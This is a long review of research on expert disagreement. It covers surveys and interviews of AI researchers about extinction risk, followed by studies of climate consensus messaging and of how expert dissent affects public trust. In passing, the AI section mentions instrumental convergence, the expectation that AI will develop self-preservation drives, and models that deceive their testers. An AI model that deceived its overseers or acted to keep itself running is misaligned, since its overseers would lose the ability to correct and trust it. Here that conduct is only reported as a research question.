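People who train AI systems know how those systems work and fail. Much of the case for extinction risk depends on technical claims, such as the claim that engineers can't inspect the goals inside a neural network, and machine-learning researchers can judge these better than most people. Researchers agree fairly well on some technical questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person.

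But whether AI kills everyone also depends on what companies, armies and governments do, and machine learning researchers don't get practice at forecasting that in their work. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating respondents as if they had privileged access to the future. They also cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. If that holds for AI, the most confident people may not be those who know the systems best.

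Researchers also have to decide who counts as an AI researcher. O'Donovan and colleagues drew names for their own survey at random from 165,226 people who had posted papers in AI-related categories of an online archive. Their list includes scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. Three quarters of respondents said their job mostly involves AI, and 32 said it doesn't involve AI at all. AI Impacts uses a narrower list, but it probably misses many people at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to, as Portfolio notes.

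In the O'Donovan survey, 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. The relevant group also includes the 4% who named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will follow human values and stay under human direction. Together they make up at most about 7% of the answers, fewer than the 10.6% who named malicious use.

### Studying the risk itself

Someone who builds AI may know little about the research on how it could escape control. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, some of his own contacts and the fellows of an AI safety programme. The 111 people who replied, about 10%, are another convenience sample.

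Field asked respondents how well they knew several technical terms, including *instrumental convergence*. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. Field writes in his abstract that only this group had "heard of" it, which understates how familiar it was, because the 63% he counts as unfamiliar include people who had heard the term but knew nothing more about it.

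The answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch off any that misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Compared with the first group, they wanted to build AGI later, knew more of the safety terms, and knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

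| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

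Means are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The safety researchers' answers differ from everyone else's on nearly everything, but there were very few of them. There were probably seven, since every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh. The abstract rounds the 77% up to 78%.

Presenting that 77% as a consensus would hide a lot of disagreement. Since 43% of respondents thought that catastrophic risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone can think that researchers should take a danger seriously and also that the public has heard too much about it.

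Field suggests that many people are sceptical because they haven't read the safety literature. Of those who knew about *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought that we can always turn off a misbehaving system, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. But scepticism could easily be why people haven't read the literature, since those who find the danger silly have less reason to read about it. The links are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

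His reading experiment was a better test. He randomly assigned each respondent one short text. Some read an excerpt about the dangers of advanced technology, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or one of two other writers. Others read a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. If ignorance explains much of the scepticism, the excerpts about danger should have worried people more. Their views barely moved, and Field found no significant effect. The result doesn't support his explanation, though he could have missed a modest effect, since only 87 people reached the end of this part and each read so little.

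Leaving the question to people who study the risk poses a problem. They know the arguments best, but most of them chose the subject because they already found the arguments convincing. An observer can't tell how much of their high estimates comes from what they learned and how much from what they believed before they started.

### A record of good forecasts

Superforecasters avoid part of this problem because they earned their reputation on other subjects. They also don't seem to dismiss AI harm in general. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

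Success with ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to rare disasters. Suppose that one forecaster gives each of 20 independent disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 10% chance, and none of them happens. The probability of that outcome is 82% (0.99²⁰) if the first forecaster is right and 12% (0.90²⁰) if the second is. This is useful evidence, favouring the first forecaster by about seven to one. But if the forecasts had been 0.1% and 1%, the probabilities would be 98% and 82%, and the same outcome would barely help show which forecaster was right.

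Forecasters can also have too little technical knowledge to notice when a question differs from those they are used to. Someone who has done well by assuming that dramatic change usually doesn't happen will do badly when it does. The specialists in the tournament could reasonably suspect the superforecasters of relying on that assumption, just as the superforecasters could suspect the specialists of being too attached to their subject.

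### Working inside the laboratories

Employees of the leading AI companies see new systems before anyone else. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, outsiders will be judging the technology by older or weaker versions.

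The interviews were about the possibility that AI will take over AI research. Each system could then help build a better successor, and progress could speed up until humans no longer take part. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Interviewees disagreed about how near it is, with current company staff mostly seeing a clear path through steady improvements and academics more often expecting obstacles that need new ideas. This technical disagreement probably explains part of the disagreement about extinction, because someone who expects the methods to stall has less reason to worry about what follows. The interviewers didn't ask for a probability of extinction, though, so the study doesn't measure how far apart the two groups are on that.

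The interviewees offered different explanations for the split. One person from a company said colleagues had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be wrong. Company staff also said their leaders encourage discussion of these scenarios. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, formed by decades of failed promises about AI. One said colleagues who bring up an intelligence explosion may be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These pressures could make company staff too credulous and academics too dismissive.

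Company staff have a financial interest too. Some of the more sceptical interviewees pointed out that laboratories depend on investors and so gain from exaggerating what their systems can do. People who believe strongly in AI also often leave universities for these companies, which creates a selection effect. However, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the 3% in the O'Donovan survey was about the same in academia and industry. That suggests the split may not extend to industry as a whole, most of which doesn't build the largest models.

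These findings depend on a small, hand-picked sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal networks or recommendations. The team deliberately looked for contrary views, which is sensible for learning people's reasons but makes the counts a poor guide to how common each view is.

### How an outsider can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up the general problem in a 2001 paper. A layperson who hears two experts contradict each other usually can't check their premises, but Goldman thought that five kinds of evidence could still help:

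- the arguments each expert gives, including how well they answer the other's objections;
- how many other experts agree with each side;
- what qualified people say about the experts' competence, including through degrees and prizes;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their past record of being right.

Goldman was careful about head counts. Suppose that expert X has endorsed a claim *H*, and that Y then endorses it as well. Y's agreement is further evidence for *H* only if

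*P*(Y agrees | X agrees and *H* is true) > *P*(Y agrees | X agrees and *H* is false).

If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. A thousand such disciples would add nothing either. Y's agreement counts for more if Y would have noticed a mistake and said so.

Most of the surveys in this field look weaker by this test. Many people at the February summit had read the same books. Before and during the event, the organisers also circulated memos on what to prioritise, and some attendees read them before answering the survey. The 25 interviewees generally said that their colleagues thought much as they did. Climate scientists influence one another too, but many have checked the main finding with separate measurements. AI experts who agree about extinction have mostly examined the same arguments, so their number should count for less.

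Credentials don't settle the matter, since LeCun disagrees with both people who shared his Turing Award. Discounting everyone with a stake in the answer would leave an outsider with few people to listen to. Those stakes could also bias experts in different directions. An AI company may profit if people think its product is powerful, but not if governments restrict it. LeCun runs an AI start-up, and researchers at safety organisations depend on donors who think the risk is large.

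Goldman's last criterion seems the most promising, because a layperson can often check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. Anyone can see whether an astronomer was right about an eclipse. Similarly, an outsider can check who correctly predicted what AI systems would be able to do by a given year. Such a record would show who understands the pace of progress, though not directly who is right about extinction.

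### The case that nobody is an expert

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the search for the right experts. Their 2024 essay on extinction probabilities considers three ways of justifying such a number. Insurers use past cases, but there are none of extinction by AI. Astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from an asteroid, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop. That leaves personal judgement, and they see no reason for a government to give one person's judgement special authority when nobody can test that person's skill at making such forecasts.

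Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the survey's questions encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen. The Nordic researchers who declined to give Svenska Dagbladet an estimate may have had a similar objection.

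The argument is strong against precise numbers. If one group says 3% and another says 25%, neither has an accepted way to show that the other is wrong. The argument is also a good reason to distrust averages across groups, since the guesses being averaged are untested.

Some people are plainly better informed than others about the smaller questions that make up the question of extinction, which is a reason to take their knowledge into account. Machine-learning researchers can say whether a training method is improving, safety researchers can test whether a model resists correction, and people who study governments can judge whether a state would intervene in time. In 22 of the 25 interviews, participants discussed milestones or evidence that would change their minds. One professor's example was an AI that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. Predictions about such milestones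 come true or fail within years, so people can build a track record by making them.

Ignorance also doesn't favour low estimates. If nobody has special knowledge about extinction, then LeCun doesn't know enough to rule it out, and Yudkowsky doesn't know enough to be nearly certain of it. A Bloomberg article takes roughly this position, according to Insider.gr's Greek account, *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*. Its best answer to whether AI will kill us all is that nobody knows, and its second-best is that it probably won't but the odds are worryingly high. It describes the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys as the best available attempt at an estimate, because the institute also asks specific questions and measures over time how accurate the answers were.

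Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that knowing the parts is not enough. A forecaster might predict every milestone correctly until machines outperform people, and still be wrong about what the machines do next. Engineers can study early versions of the problem, such as models that deceive their testers, but they have to assume that more capable systems will fail in similar ways. Field's two clusters disagree about this assumption, and neither yet has a record of being right about it.

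## How far do consensus messages change beliefs about climate change?

People who read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet raise their estimate of scientific agreement a lot. They become slightly surer that humans are the cause and perhaps slightly more worried, while their support for action changes little or not at all. Experiments on tens of thousands of people have found roughly this pattern, but researchers still disagree about why the effects on belief, worry and support are smaller, and whether they are large enough to matter.

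### From a percentage to support for action

The gateway belief model explains the pattern as a causal chain in which the message changes perceived consensus, which changes belief and worry, which then change support for action. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) proposed a version in which the message can affect support only through this chain.

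Consensus messages can change people's beliefs without teaching them climate science. In *The Gateway Belief Model (GBM)*, van der Linden (2021) argues that people use expert agreement as a shortcut because they assume that experts who agree are probably right. He also thinks it is easier to correct someone's idea of what scientists believe than to change a deep-rooted worldview. Many experimenters ask people to estimate the level of agreement before revealing the true figure, to draw attention to the error. In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015) found that people gave higher estimates of agreement after reading a precise figure than after reading a statement without one.

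Researchers test the chain with *mediation analysis*, which splits the effect of a message into an indirect part, which passes through some intermediate variable, and a direct part, which does not. Here is an invented example in which everyone answers on scales from 0 to 100. The message raises perceived consensus by 20 points. Each extra point of perceived consensus raises belief by 0.2 points, and each extra point of belief raises support by 0.25 points. The indirect effect on support is the product of the three numbers:

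20 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 1 point.

In this example, a 20-point rise in perceived scientific agreement raises belief by 4 points and policy support by only 1, even though every link works as the model predicts. Effects this small are realistic because people have other reasons for their opinions. A lorry driver may accept that scientists agree, become a little surer that they are right, and still oppose a carbon tax because of his fuel bill.

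The difficulty with mediation analysis is that researchers can randomise who sees the message but not who changes their estimate of the consensus. If some respondents guess what the researchers hope to find and raise all their answers the second time they are asked, changes in perceived consensus would correlate with changes in belief even if neither caused the other.

### The 2015 experiment and Kahan's reanalysis

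Van der Linden's team asked 1,104 Americans the same climate questions twice during an online survey. Between the two rounds, ten groups saw the 97% message in different forms, such as plain text, a pie chart or a metaphor, while a control group read unrelated news. The message raised perceived consensus by 12.8 points on average. Each one-point rise in perceived consensus was associated with a rise of 0.12 points in belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 in belief that humans cause it, and 0.07 in worry.

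The paper gives a coefficient for every link, so a reader can calculate the model's predicted effect on support. For the 12.8-point change, the model predicts increases of about 1.5 points in belief in climate change, 1.9 points in belief in human causation and 1.3 points in worry. Together, these raise predicted support by about half a point on a 100-point scale.

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how group loyalties affect beliefs about science, reanalysed the data in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (Kahan, 2017). He objected that the team had never reported whether people who saw the message ended up with different beliefs from people who did not. When he compared the two groups, they differed by 1.3 points on belief in climate change, 2.6 on human causation, 2.5 on worry and 2.5 on support, and none of these differences was statistically significant. For belief and support,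 a table in the original paper had pooled the message groups with the control group, so the increases it reported did not show the message's effect. Belief in climate change rose equally in the message and control groups.

Kahan concluded that every link after perceived consensus was only a correlation, a weakness the 2015 paper had criticised in earlier surveys. He also found that nearly a third of those who saw the message answered exactly 97% when asked again about scientific agreement. This suggests that the message's large effect on perceived consensus partly measures whether people remember a number they have just read.

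Van der Linden answers that mediation does not require a significant total effect, because an experiment can be large enough to detect each step but too small to detect the total effect. He and his co-authors also argued that Kahan should have compared how far each person moved between the two rounds, which is a more sensitive test. By that test, the message significantly raised worry and belief in human causation, but the evidence for effects on belief in climate change and on support was weaker.

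Kahan was right that the 2015 results did not establish that the message raised support, but the experiment could hardly have detected the half-point increase that the model predicts. If the eleven groups were about equal in size, the control group had only about a hundred people, and his comparison of support has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. His null result is therefore very weak evidence against the model.

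### Larger samples

In a study published in 2019, van der Linden and two colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans, chosen to balance liberals and conservatives. This time the message significantly raised every measure, including support for action. Van der Linden reports that the largest effect was on perceived consensus (*d* = 0.88) and the smallest on support (*d* = 0.09).

*Cohen's d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.88 means that a random person from the message group gives a higher answer than a random person from the control group 73% of the time. With a *d* of 0.09, this happens 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

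The replication largely answers Kahan's complaint about missing effects, since it compares randomly assigned groups and doesn't rely on mediation. It does less to confirm that the message affects support through beliefs and worry. A small effect remained after the team accounted for both, so the message seems to have also affected support in another way.

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines, each testing a single exposure to a consensus message. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) combined 20 American samples on climate change alone. They used Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples.

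Nearly all this evidence came from rich, mostly English-speaking countries until *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 10,527 people, mostly through social media and mailing lists, for what they described as a survey about popular news topics. Participants estimated how many climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, then read a statement supposedly chosen at random from a large database of media statements. One group read the 97% message, another read a longer version, and the control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day. Everyone then read a paragraph about the film *Dune 2* as a distraction before answering the climate questions again.

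The 97% message raised perceived consensus in every country. It also slightly raised belief in climate change (*d* = 0.06) and in human causation (*d* = 0.10). The effect on worry was similarly small (*d* = 0.05), and its confidence interval just included zero. The message had no clear effect on support for action. The results for support were about 1.6 times as likely if the message had no effect as if it had one.

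| Test | Sample | Perceived consensus | Own beliefs and worry | Support for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 replication, in van der Linden | 6,301 Americans | 0.88 | Between 0.09 and 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Van Stekelenburg and colleagues | 43 experiments, three topics | 0.55 | 0.12 (belief only) | – |
| Rode and colleagues | 19,200 Americans in 20 samples | – | 0.09, with support included | – |
| Većkalov and colleagues, 97% message | About 7,000 people in 27 countries | 0.47 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.02 |

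The two large experiments' results on support may differ less than they seem to. The message raised perceived consensus about half as much in the 27 countries as in the 2019 replication. If support also rose half as much, we would expect a *d* of about 0.05, which is within the margin of error around 0.02. The international participants also had less to learn, since on average they already put the consensus at about 85%. Two thirds of them had a university degree and four fifths lived in towns or cities, so people less familiar with climate science might respond more strongly.

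### Do conservatives push back?

Kahan also has a theory that consensus messages could push American conservatives and liberals further apart. He and his colleagues argue that people judge evidence, including evidence about what experts think, by whether it fits their group's values. On this view, a conservative who hears that nearly all climate scientists agree may distrust the claim and become more hostile to the science, while a liberal becomes more convinced.

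In one experiment Kahan cites, information about the consensus reduced acceptance of climate science among Americans with strong free-market views. In another, it had the opposite of the intended effect on politically sophisticated Republicans.

Most other results go against Kahan's view. In the 2019 replication, conservatives updated their beliefs more than liberals did. Van der Linden describes another national sample in which highly educated conservatives were especially unlikely to accept the consensus at first, as Kahan would expect, but moved towards it after reading the message. He suggests that people find it less threatening to learn what scientists think than to be told to support a policy, because they can accept the information without abandoning their own side.

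In the 27-country experiment, too, people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others, mainly because they started further from the true figure. If a left-leaning and a right-leaning person both start at 75%, the left-leaning person is likely to move further. Being on the right therefore seems to make people somewhat less receptive, but it doesn't make them move away from the true figure.

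Other critics focus on *reactance*, the anger and urge to argue back that people feel when they sense pressure. Rode and colleagues describe a series of papers on this from 2019 to 2021. Ma and colleagues found that Republicans and independents who doubted climate change reported more reactance after a consensus message. Van der Linden's team disputed this, though they found that conservatives considered the message more manipulative than liberals did. Chinn and Hart then tested both teams' designs and again found reactance, mainly among Republicans. Van der Linden's team replied that the difference between the parties was small.

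Ma and colleagues also used mediation analysis to argue that reactance lowered support for climate policy. Their argument has the same form as van der Linden's, but the mediator is annoyance rather than perceived consensus, and the effect is negative. Both could be right, since a message may slightly persuade and slightly irritate the same person. The combined effect is what matters to a campaigner, and researchers can measure it by comparing randomly assigned groups.

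Across 20 American samples, the pooled effect of consensus messages on climate attitudes was 0.11 for liberals, 0.08 for moderates and 0.06 for conservatives. The difference between liberals and conservatives was not statistically significant, but with so few samples, Rode and colleagues could have missed a modest one. The confidence interval for conservatives runs from almost exactly zero to 0.13, so a substantial average backfire is unlikely. However, the messages may have almost no effect on conservatives, and they could still alienate some small groups.

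Other ways of persuading people about climate change, such as appeals to emotion or morality, worked about as well as consensus messages, and their effects didn't clearly differ by political group either. Political identity probably isn't the main reason the effects are so small, because liberals also barely changed their minds.

### What remains after a week, and what it is worth

Most experimenters measure beliefs minutes after showing the message. One of the studies that van der Linden reviews found that about half of the effect disappeared within a week. In a study by Deryugina and Shurchkov, which Kahan discusses, people at first became surer that humans are causing climate change. Six months later, their answers no longer differed significantly from those they had given before the message.

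Outside the laboratory, people also hear the opposite message. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, the consensus message raised perceived consensus by about 20 points, but a misleading counter-message shown alongside it cancelled the gain. In *The gateway (mis)belief model*, Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025) reanalysed two experiments to test whether the model also works in reverse. Misinformation lowered estimates of scientific agreement, and lower estimates were associated with weaker beliefs and less support for action. This makes the model more plausible, but the evidence for the later links again comes from mediation analysis, so Kahan's objection applies to them too.

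Repeating a consensus message could keep its effect from fading, but Većkalov and colleagues expect the benefits to diminish as people become familiar with the message, because those who already knew it changed their estimates less. Repetition may still help where people keep hearing contrary claims.

The evidence that consensus messages increase support for climate policies is weaker still. Deryugina and Shurchkov found no increase even immediately after the message, and Bolsen and Druckman also found none in a separate experiment. The studies led by van der Linden in 2015 and Većkalov in 2024 asked whether people, or society, should do more or less to reduce climate change, without asking about any particular policy. Someone can answer "more" and still vote against measures that would cost them money. The *d* of 0.09 from the replication is therefore poor evidence that a consensus message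 would win votes for a carbon tax.

Defenders of the messages reply that nobody should expect much more from one sentence. It doesn't mention policy, and a campaign can show it to millions of people at almost no cost. This is reasonable, though a tiny effect on millions of people matters only if it lasts long enough to influence what they do.

Public knowledge of the consensus has improved slowly. In 2014, 12% of Americans put scientific agreement at 90% or higher (van der Linden et al.), and in 2020 about 20% did (Rode et al.). Campaigns may have contributed to the rise, but these polls can't separate their effect from the effects of news coverage or hotter summers. The polls suggest that most Americans either never received the message or didn't retain it.

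### Vaccines and genetically modified food

Climate change is unusually political, so consensus messages might work differently on other subjects. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues found very similar effects for climate change and genetically modified food, but had too few experiments on vaccines to draw a conclusion.

In an early vaccine trial, *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, van der Linden and two co-authors compared 163 people who read about medical agreement with 43 who did not. Perceived consensus was six points higher in the message group (*d* = 0.60), belief that vaccines cause autism was lower (0.55), and support for vaccines was higher (0.44). The effect on support was three quarters as large as the effect on perceived consensus, compared with a tenth as large in the climate replication. The control group had only 43 people,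 so the true effect on support could easily be a quarter of the estimate.

Larger or later trials have been less encouraging. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (2024) found that people who perceived more agreement among scientists were also more supportive of vaccination. But it found no evidence that a message increased support, even though the message raised perceived consensus by about ten points. Kahan warned that researchers using mediation analysis could mistake this kind of correlation for an effect of the message.

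*When experts matter* reports experiments on 5,087 people in Spain, with hypotheses and methods registered in advance. No version of the consensus message changed beliefs about vaccines. Misperceptions about genetically modified food were especially common in the sample, and on that topic the message raised perceived consensus and belief that the food is safe, and reduced support for a ban. A message may have more effect when people are badly mistaken about expert opinion and have thought little about the subject.

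Some people may also not see why agreement among scientists matters. In *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus*, Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2021) taught American adults with false beliefs why scientific consensus is valuable and how to recognise it, then told them about the consensus. This corrected more false beliefs about genetically modified food than the consensus message alone, but it may not have helped with climate change.

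*Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* describes the most impressive result, which is about behaviour. In a large field study in the Czech Republic, people who learned how widely doctors trust the COVID-19 vaccines were more likely to get vaccinated. It may have helped that the doctors' opinion bore directly on a decision people were about to make, whereas readers of the climate message learn a fact about the atmosphere and must work out for themselves what to do.

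### Telling people that scientists see a crisis

In the 27-country experiment, the longer message followed the usual sentence about human-caused warming with the statement that "88% of climate scientists agree that climate change constitutes a crisis". This is the closest parallel in the climate research to telling people that experts consider a danger serious. Calling climate change a crisis is partly a judgement about how much the consequences matter and how urgently people should respond. The 88% figure came from a survey of authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, so the message presented the opinion of one group of specialists as that of climate scientists in general.

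Većkalov and colleagues predicted that people who read both sentences would see climate change as more of a crisis, worry more and support action more than people who read only the first. This was reasonable, because many people accept that the climate is changing without thinking it urgent, and a warning about urgency seems closer to a call for action than a statement about causes does.

The extra sentence had none of these effects. Compared with the 97% message alone, the longer version changed belief in a crisis by −0.02 standard deviations, worry by −0.01 and support by zero. The data were about eleven times as likely if the extra sentence had no effect on belief in a crisis as if it strengthened that belief. The ratios were nine for worry and four for support. Participants did learn the new figure. Those who read both sentences gave higher estimates of agreement about a crisis than the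 control group (*d* = 0.23), and they were more confident in their estimates than those who read only the 97% message (*d* = 0.44).

One likely explanation is that participants had little to correct. Before seeing any message, they estimated expert agreement that climate change is a crisis at about 84% on average, four percentage points below the survey figure. Fewer than half underestimated it, and the German sample slightly overestimated it. The model predicts little change in belief when people already perceive the consensus accurately, so the result doesn't show that a message about seriousness would fail with people who greatly underestimate how many experts are concerned.

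No group read only the 88% sentence, so it is unclear whether it would have worked better or worse than the 97% sentence. It may have added little for readers who had just learned that nearly all climate scientists agree on the cause. By the end, people who had read only the 97% message were already slightly more likely than the control group to consider climate change a crisis (*d* = 0.06).

Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% agreement may be too low to convince people. Readers can dismiss the 3% of scientists outside a 97% consensus as a few eccentrics, but 88% leaves about one in eight who do not call climate change a crisis. Earlier studies found that even a little visible dissent can weaken a consensus message.

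## What does visible disagreement among experts do to belief and trust?

People who see experts disagree become less sure of the disputed claim and sometimes trust the experts less, though the average effects are small. Disagreement about the size of a danger can instead strengthen belief in it, because people who hear two estimates tend to lean towards the higher one.

### How much dissent it takes

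Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, described different levels of scientific agreement, including 60%, 80% and 98%, to 3,331 people in two survey experiments. Support for environmental policy was weaker when agreement was lower, and they concluded that even modest dissent reduces support. The effect did not depend on respondents' socioeconomic background.

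*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) reports that higher agreement raised support only among people who already trusted scientists. It lowered support among those with little trust, possibly because near-unanimity looked to them like collusion. In the 27-country experiment, people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates of the consensus more than others did. The two findings are compatible because someone can learn that scientists agree and resent it.

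Survey evidence fits the main result. In *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions*, Ding, Maibach and colleagues found that Americans who think scientists disagree about global warming are less certain that it is happening and less supportive of climate policy. This correlation doesn't show that perceived disagreement lowers support, since people who oppose the policy may prefer to believe that scientists are divided.

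It isn't obviously a mistake to lose confidence when experts split. Suppose that each of 100 experts judges a yes-or-no question independently and is right 60% of the time. If 60 say yes and 40 say no, the 20 extra votes multiply the odds in favour of "yes" by

(0.6 / 0.4)²⁰ ≈ 3,300.

Experts who copy one another, like the disciples in Goldman's argument, add far less evidence. If the 100 experts form five such schools of thought and three of the schools say yes, yes leads by only one independent vote, and the odds rise by a factor of 1.5. A member of the public who reads "60% of experts agree" cannot tell whether the experts reached their views independently or copied one another.

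### Disagreement compared with other kinds of uncertainty

Scientists can be uncertain without disagreeing. Gustafson and Rice reviewed 48 papers, which reported 68 experiments on nearly 39,000 people, and sorted the messages by the kind of uncertainty they described:

- *Consensus uncertainty* is disagreement among experts or between studies.
- *Technical uncertainty* is a stated range or probability, such as "7–15 cm" or "a 65% chance".
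- *Deficient uncertainty* is a known gap, as in "more research is still needed".
- *Scientific uncertainty* is the general possibility that later research will change the picture.

Of the kinds of uncertainty studied, disagreement among experts did the most harm. It reduced belief, credibility or a similar measure in 17 of the roughly 30 papers that tested it, while giving ranges or probabilities had only positive effects or none. Gustafson and Rice suggest that disagreement is the only kind of uncertainty that gives the audience direct evidence against a claim, because it implies that some qualified person rejects the claim.

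The count makes disagreement look somewhat worse than it is. In about five of the 17 papers, the only harm listed is that readers thought scientists were less certain, which is roughly what they had been told. The table also includes a 2006 experiment on electromagnetic fields in which disagreement improved people's ratings of the state of scientific knowledge, although Gustafson and Rice write that disagreement never had a positive effect. Many of the samples were small, and a count of significant results doesn't measure the size of the effects.

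*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) estimated the effect sizes from 71 studies with 62,895 participants. It combined known gaps and the possibility of future change into one category. The table gives Cohen's *d*, with an asterisk for effects reported as statistically significant.

| What the message describes | Perceived uncertainty | Credibility | Attitudes and beliefs | Intended behaviour |
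|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.41* | −0.08 | −0.12* | −0.12 |
| A range or probability | 0.13* | −0.06 | −0.15* | 0.04 |
| Gaps or possible change | 0.29* | 0.09* | −0.05 | −0.07 |

People notice disagreement among experts more than other kinds of uncertainty, but its average effect on the credibility of the message and its source is too small to distinguish from zero. Its effect on attitudes is also small, about the same size as the effects of consensus messages on people's own beliefs.

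The table also seems to contradict the earlier review, because ranges and probabilities harmed attitudes at least as much as disagreement did. But the figure for ranges and probabilities, −0.15, comes from only three studies, while the figure for disagreement comes from ten. Gustafson and Rice also describe five experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, with 5,633 participants, in which uncertainty expressed in words slightly lowered trust but uncertainty expressed in numbers did not. Disagreement is still the most likely of the three to weaken belief, but the evidence that it does harm is weaker than the 2020 review suggests.

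The effect also varies by subject. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, tested all four kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans, signalling disagreement with phrases such as "although some scientists disagree". Only disagreement did harm, and only in articles about climate change. It made no difference in articles about genetically modified food labelling or dangerous machinery.

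*The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) found 68 different measures of uncertainty in 58 studies, so any average across experiments combines answers to different questions.

### How laypeople explain a dispute

Readers have reason to think less of an expert if they think the expert disagrees with another because of incompetence or bribery, but not if they think the two disagree because the subject is hard. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, asked Americans why experts would dispute 56 forecasts on subjects including climate change, crime, economics, health and terrorism. Respondents considered explanations such as incompetence, bias, the complexity of the subject and randomness.

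People with little education, or who said they knew little about the topic, were the most likely to blame experts' disagreement on incompetence. Those who said they knew more tended to blame financial or ideological bias. People with more education and those who did better on cognitive tests more often blamed the complexity and randomness of the world. Across similar studies, including Dieckmann and Johnson's from 2019, laypeople have cited self-interest and incompetence fairly often and the difficulty of the subject less often.

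People who felt well informed were the ones who suspected bias. They may have felt informed because they had followed a public quarrel about the topic, including each side's accusations about the other's motives. The study measured what people already thought, so it can't show whether their knowledge caused the suspicion.

Experts differ in how openly they discuss their own disputes. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* compared the views of 3,367 climate scientists, climate policy experts, astrophysicists and laypeople. Astrophysicists who study cosmic rays were more willing than climate scientists to acknowledge disagreement in their field, and less inclined to dismiss someone with an unusual view as a non-expert. Their data are less conclusive, but they also have less to lose by admitting a dispute because their field faces no organized opposition.

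van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, tested whether it matters who the dissenter is. They ran the same basic experiment on 105 Australian students, 110 people from 22 countries and 105 Australian adults. Each participant read 16 news items of about 50 words in which a scientist made a claim and another person of equal rank called such findings "debatable". The dissenter either worked in the relevant field or in another one, and either had a stake in the matter or had none mentioned. In one item, for example, the professor who disputed a claim worked for a maker of weight-loss pills.

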